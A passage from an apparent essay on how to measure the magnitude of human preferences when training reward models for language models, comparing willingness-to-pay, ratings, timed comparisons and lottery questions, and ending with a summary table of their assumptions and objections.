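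If she is indifferent between polishing the greeting for certain and a 1 per cent chance of correcting the advice, correcting the advice is worth 100 times as much to her as polishing the greeting. Such choices determine utility except for a unit shared by all prompts and a zero point for each prompt, and they measure it in the form that training averages.

The format of the feedback matters even when we measure preferences in probabilities. Suppose answers C, B, D and A have utilities of 0, 0.7, 0.91 and 1. A 70 per cent chance of A, and otherwise C, is as good as B. A 70 per cent chance of A, and otherwise B, is as good as D. The same 70 per cent chance therefore compensates for both gaps, although one is 0.7 and the other 0.21. Caradonna shows that this kind of compensation measures differences in a logarithm of the utility, so we would have to convert back to utility before averaging.

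The main objection is that people often violate expected utility. They may also misjudge small probabilities, and the most important comparisons would involve such probabilities. If the judge treated a 1 per cent chance as 3 per cent, we would overstate the value of the advice threefold.

### Are comparisons still the better choice?

Ease is a weak argument against asking for willingness to pay, which adds only a few per cent to the time a comparison takes. It is a stronger argument against ratings, since good ones are scarce. Consistency is harder to assess. The 67 per cent agreement among Whitfill and Slocum's labellers is unimpressive, but we don't know how often they disagreed about which answer was better and how often they disagreed about its value.

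Most of the other evidence can't settle the question, because the benchmarks count how many pairs a reward model ranks correctly. A reward model with the right order and the wrong distances would get a perfect score. Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring the correlation between true and predicted distances instead, but nobody knows the true distances outside simulations.

Developers can combine different kinds of feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues' method treats a comparison with no information about the strength of the preference as an ordinary Bradley-Terry comparison, and Zhang and colleagues' method can use different prompts for comparisons and ratings. A developer could therefore collect many cheap comparisons to learn the order and a smaller set of magnitudes to fix the scale.

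| Question to the judge | Assumption that gives magnitudes | What stays free | Evidence from people | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much would you pay for the better answer? | A dollar is always worth the same, and stated sums are sincere | A zero for each prompt and a unit for each person | Right model in 90% of cases, against 83% with the order | Nobody pays, and labellers value other people's questions |
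| Is this answer acceptable? Is it good? | Valuations follow a bell curve, and the standards are the same for all prompts | One zero and one unit | None, since AI models gave the labels | A different curve gives different magnitudes |
| How good is this answer from 1 to 9? | The steps are equal | A zero and a unit for each person | Small gains from careful quality labels | The steps may be unequal |
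| Which answer is better? (timed) | Larger gaps lead to faster choices in a known way | A zero for each prompt and a unit for each person | No benefit on MultiPref | Speed also depends on reading and on how visible the difference is |
| Would you take this improvement or a chance of that one? | The judge averages utility | A zero for each prompt and a unit for each person | None | People violate expected utility |
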